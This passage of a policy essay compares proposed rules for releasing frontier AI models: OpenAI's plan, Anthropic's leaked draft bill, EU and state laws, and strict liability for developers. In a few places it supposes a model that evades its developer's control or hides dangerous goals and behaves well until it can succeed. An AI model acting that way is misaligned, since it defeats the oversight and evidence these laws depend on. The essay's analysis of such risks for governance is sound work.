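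OpenAI proposed something in between in June. Its plan would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, to evaluate a model before release. But CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation ran late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to keep up. The plan would be weaker than the 1938 drug law, which also let a product go on sale once a deadline passed but allowed the FDA to reject it before then.

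### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The bill would put the burden of proof on the government. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the danger was imminent, and that the model could kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that the harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. According to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), officials would also have to show that no alternative could prevent the harm.

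The number 50, which attracted most of the headlines, is the least unusual part of Anthropic's draft. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the thresholds came from California law, and the FRONTIER Act has them too. In California, they determine which risks a company must assess and report. Anthropic's draft gives them a much larger role by requiring the government to prove they are met before it can stop a model.

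The procedure would make this harder still. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode observed that the draft did not mention the harm from *not* blocking it. The evaluators could certify themselves, and the draft would override several state laws. Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on security and automated AI research.

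A risk can also be serious without being imminent. If a model is hiding dangerous goals and waiting for an opportunity, the government probably couldn't show imminence until the opportunity came.

There is a fair argument for involving a judge, since a court can protect a company from officials who dislike it, and the government had just withdrawn Anthropic's products under rules it would not publish. But judicial review doesn't require the government to bear the burden of proof. A law could let the department suspend a model for 60 days on credible evidence of danger, and let the developer ask a judge to lift the suspension by showing that the model was acceptably safe. The model would stay suspended while the judge decided.

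Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company will revise its draft bill. After the backlash, Cimino said the draft's language overriding state laws was not precise enough, and that it might be time to re-evaluate the thresholds.

### One doubtful model under each rule

Suppose a very large developer has finished a model in Karnofsky's grey zone. Based on the evidence, the yearly chance that the model causes a catastrophe is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, and nobody can narrow the range. The developer has followed its own published framework, which does not forbid the release, and nothing suggests that a catastrophe is imminent. The table assumes that Congress passes the proposed rules as described above.

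| | Who must show what | To whom | Standard | Could the model go out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Provider: it has assessed and reduced the risks | European Commission | "Acceptable", as the provider defines it | Yes, if the provider calls the risk acceptable; the Commission may restrict it later |
| California and New York | Developer: it follows its own framework | State officials and the public | Whatever the framework says | Yes |
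| US government practice in mid-2026 | Developer: unclear | Federal officials | Unpublished | Only if officials agree |
| MONITOR Act | Developer: the model qualifies for approval | Federal regulator | Regulator's requirements | Not until the regulator approves it |
| SAFE AI Act | Developer: the model meets federal standards | Government evaluators and the Commerce Secretary | Standards still to be written | Yes for about 18 months, then probably not |
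| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Developer: benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Licensed private verifier | Expected benefits exceed expected harm | Yes, unless the Secretary finds an imminent risk |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department: an imminent catastrophic risk | Federal judge | No deference to the department | Yes |

Regulators would keep a medicine or an airliner off the market if there were this much doubt about its safety. But every law enacted by December 2026 would allow the AI model's release. Other rules might stop it, but whether they would depends on standards that are secret or that officials have not yet written. Under MONITOR, a regulator would approve the model if it tolerated a 1 in 50 risk, but not if it accepted no more than 1 in 1,000.

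### Paying afterwards instead of proving beforehand

Lawmakers could also require no proof before release and instead make developers pay for whatever harm follows. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* proposes strict liability instead. Under that rule, someone whose pet tiger bites a neighbour has to pay, however good the cage was. The victim would still have to show that the AI caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless.

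Strict liability has attractions when safety is hard to prove. A regulator doesn't have to write technical rules for a science that barely exists, and the developer, which knows most about its model, has a reason to act on what it knows. Following industry best practice would be no defence, which Weil thinks is right because best practice may not be good enough. If the expected damages exceed the expected profit, the developer will choose to hold the model back.

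The calculation fails when the harm is larger than the developer can pay, or when nobody would be left to sue, as with extinction. Suppose a company could pay at most $100 billion, including its insurance, and a release has a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company expects to pay only $1 billion, which is 1% of the most it could pay. If it expects a profit of $5 billion, it will go ahead.

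Weil proposes making companies pay for near misses. When an AI does a small amount of harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, a court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that did not happen. This spreads the cost of a catastrophe over the near misses, which works only if that cost is no more than *kM*, where *k* is the number of near misses for each catastrophe and *M* is the most a company can pay. With 1,000 near misses and *M* at $100 billion, the limit is $100 trillion. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, which would take 800,000 near misses to cover.

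The number could also be close to zero, because the AI that people fear most would behave well until it could succeed. When a near miss does occur, the court has to decide how close it came to catastrophe. Experts already disagree about how close the Hugging Face attack came. A judge setting punitive damages would still have to choose between them or, if neither side could prove its case, decide which one bears the burden of proof.

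Strict liability is therefore a good rule for harms that a company can pay for, such as a hacked hospital database. SAFE sensibly combines a form of liability with control over releases. For the largest risks, Weil accepts that if smaller incidents that warn of larger ones are rare, governments may need a further safeguard, such as FDA-style approval before release.
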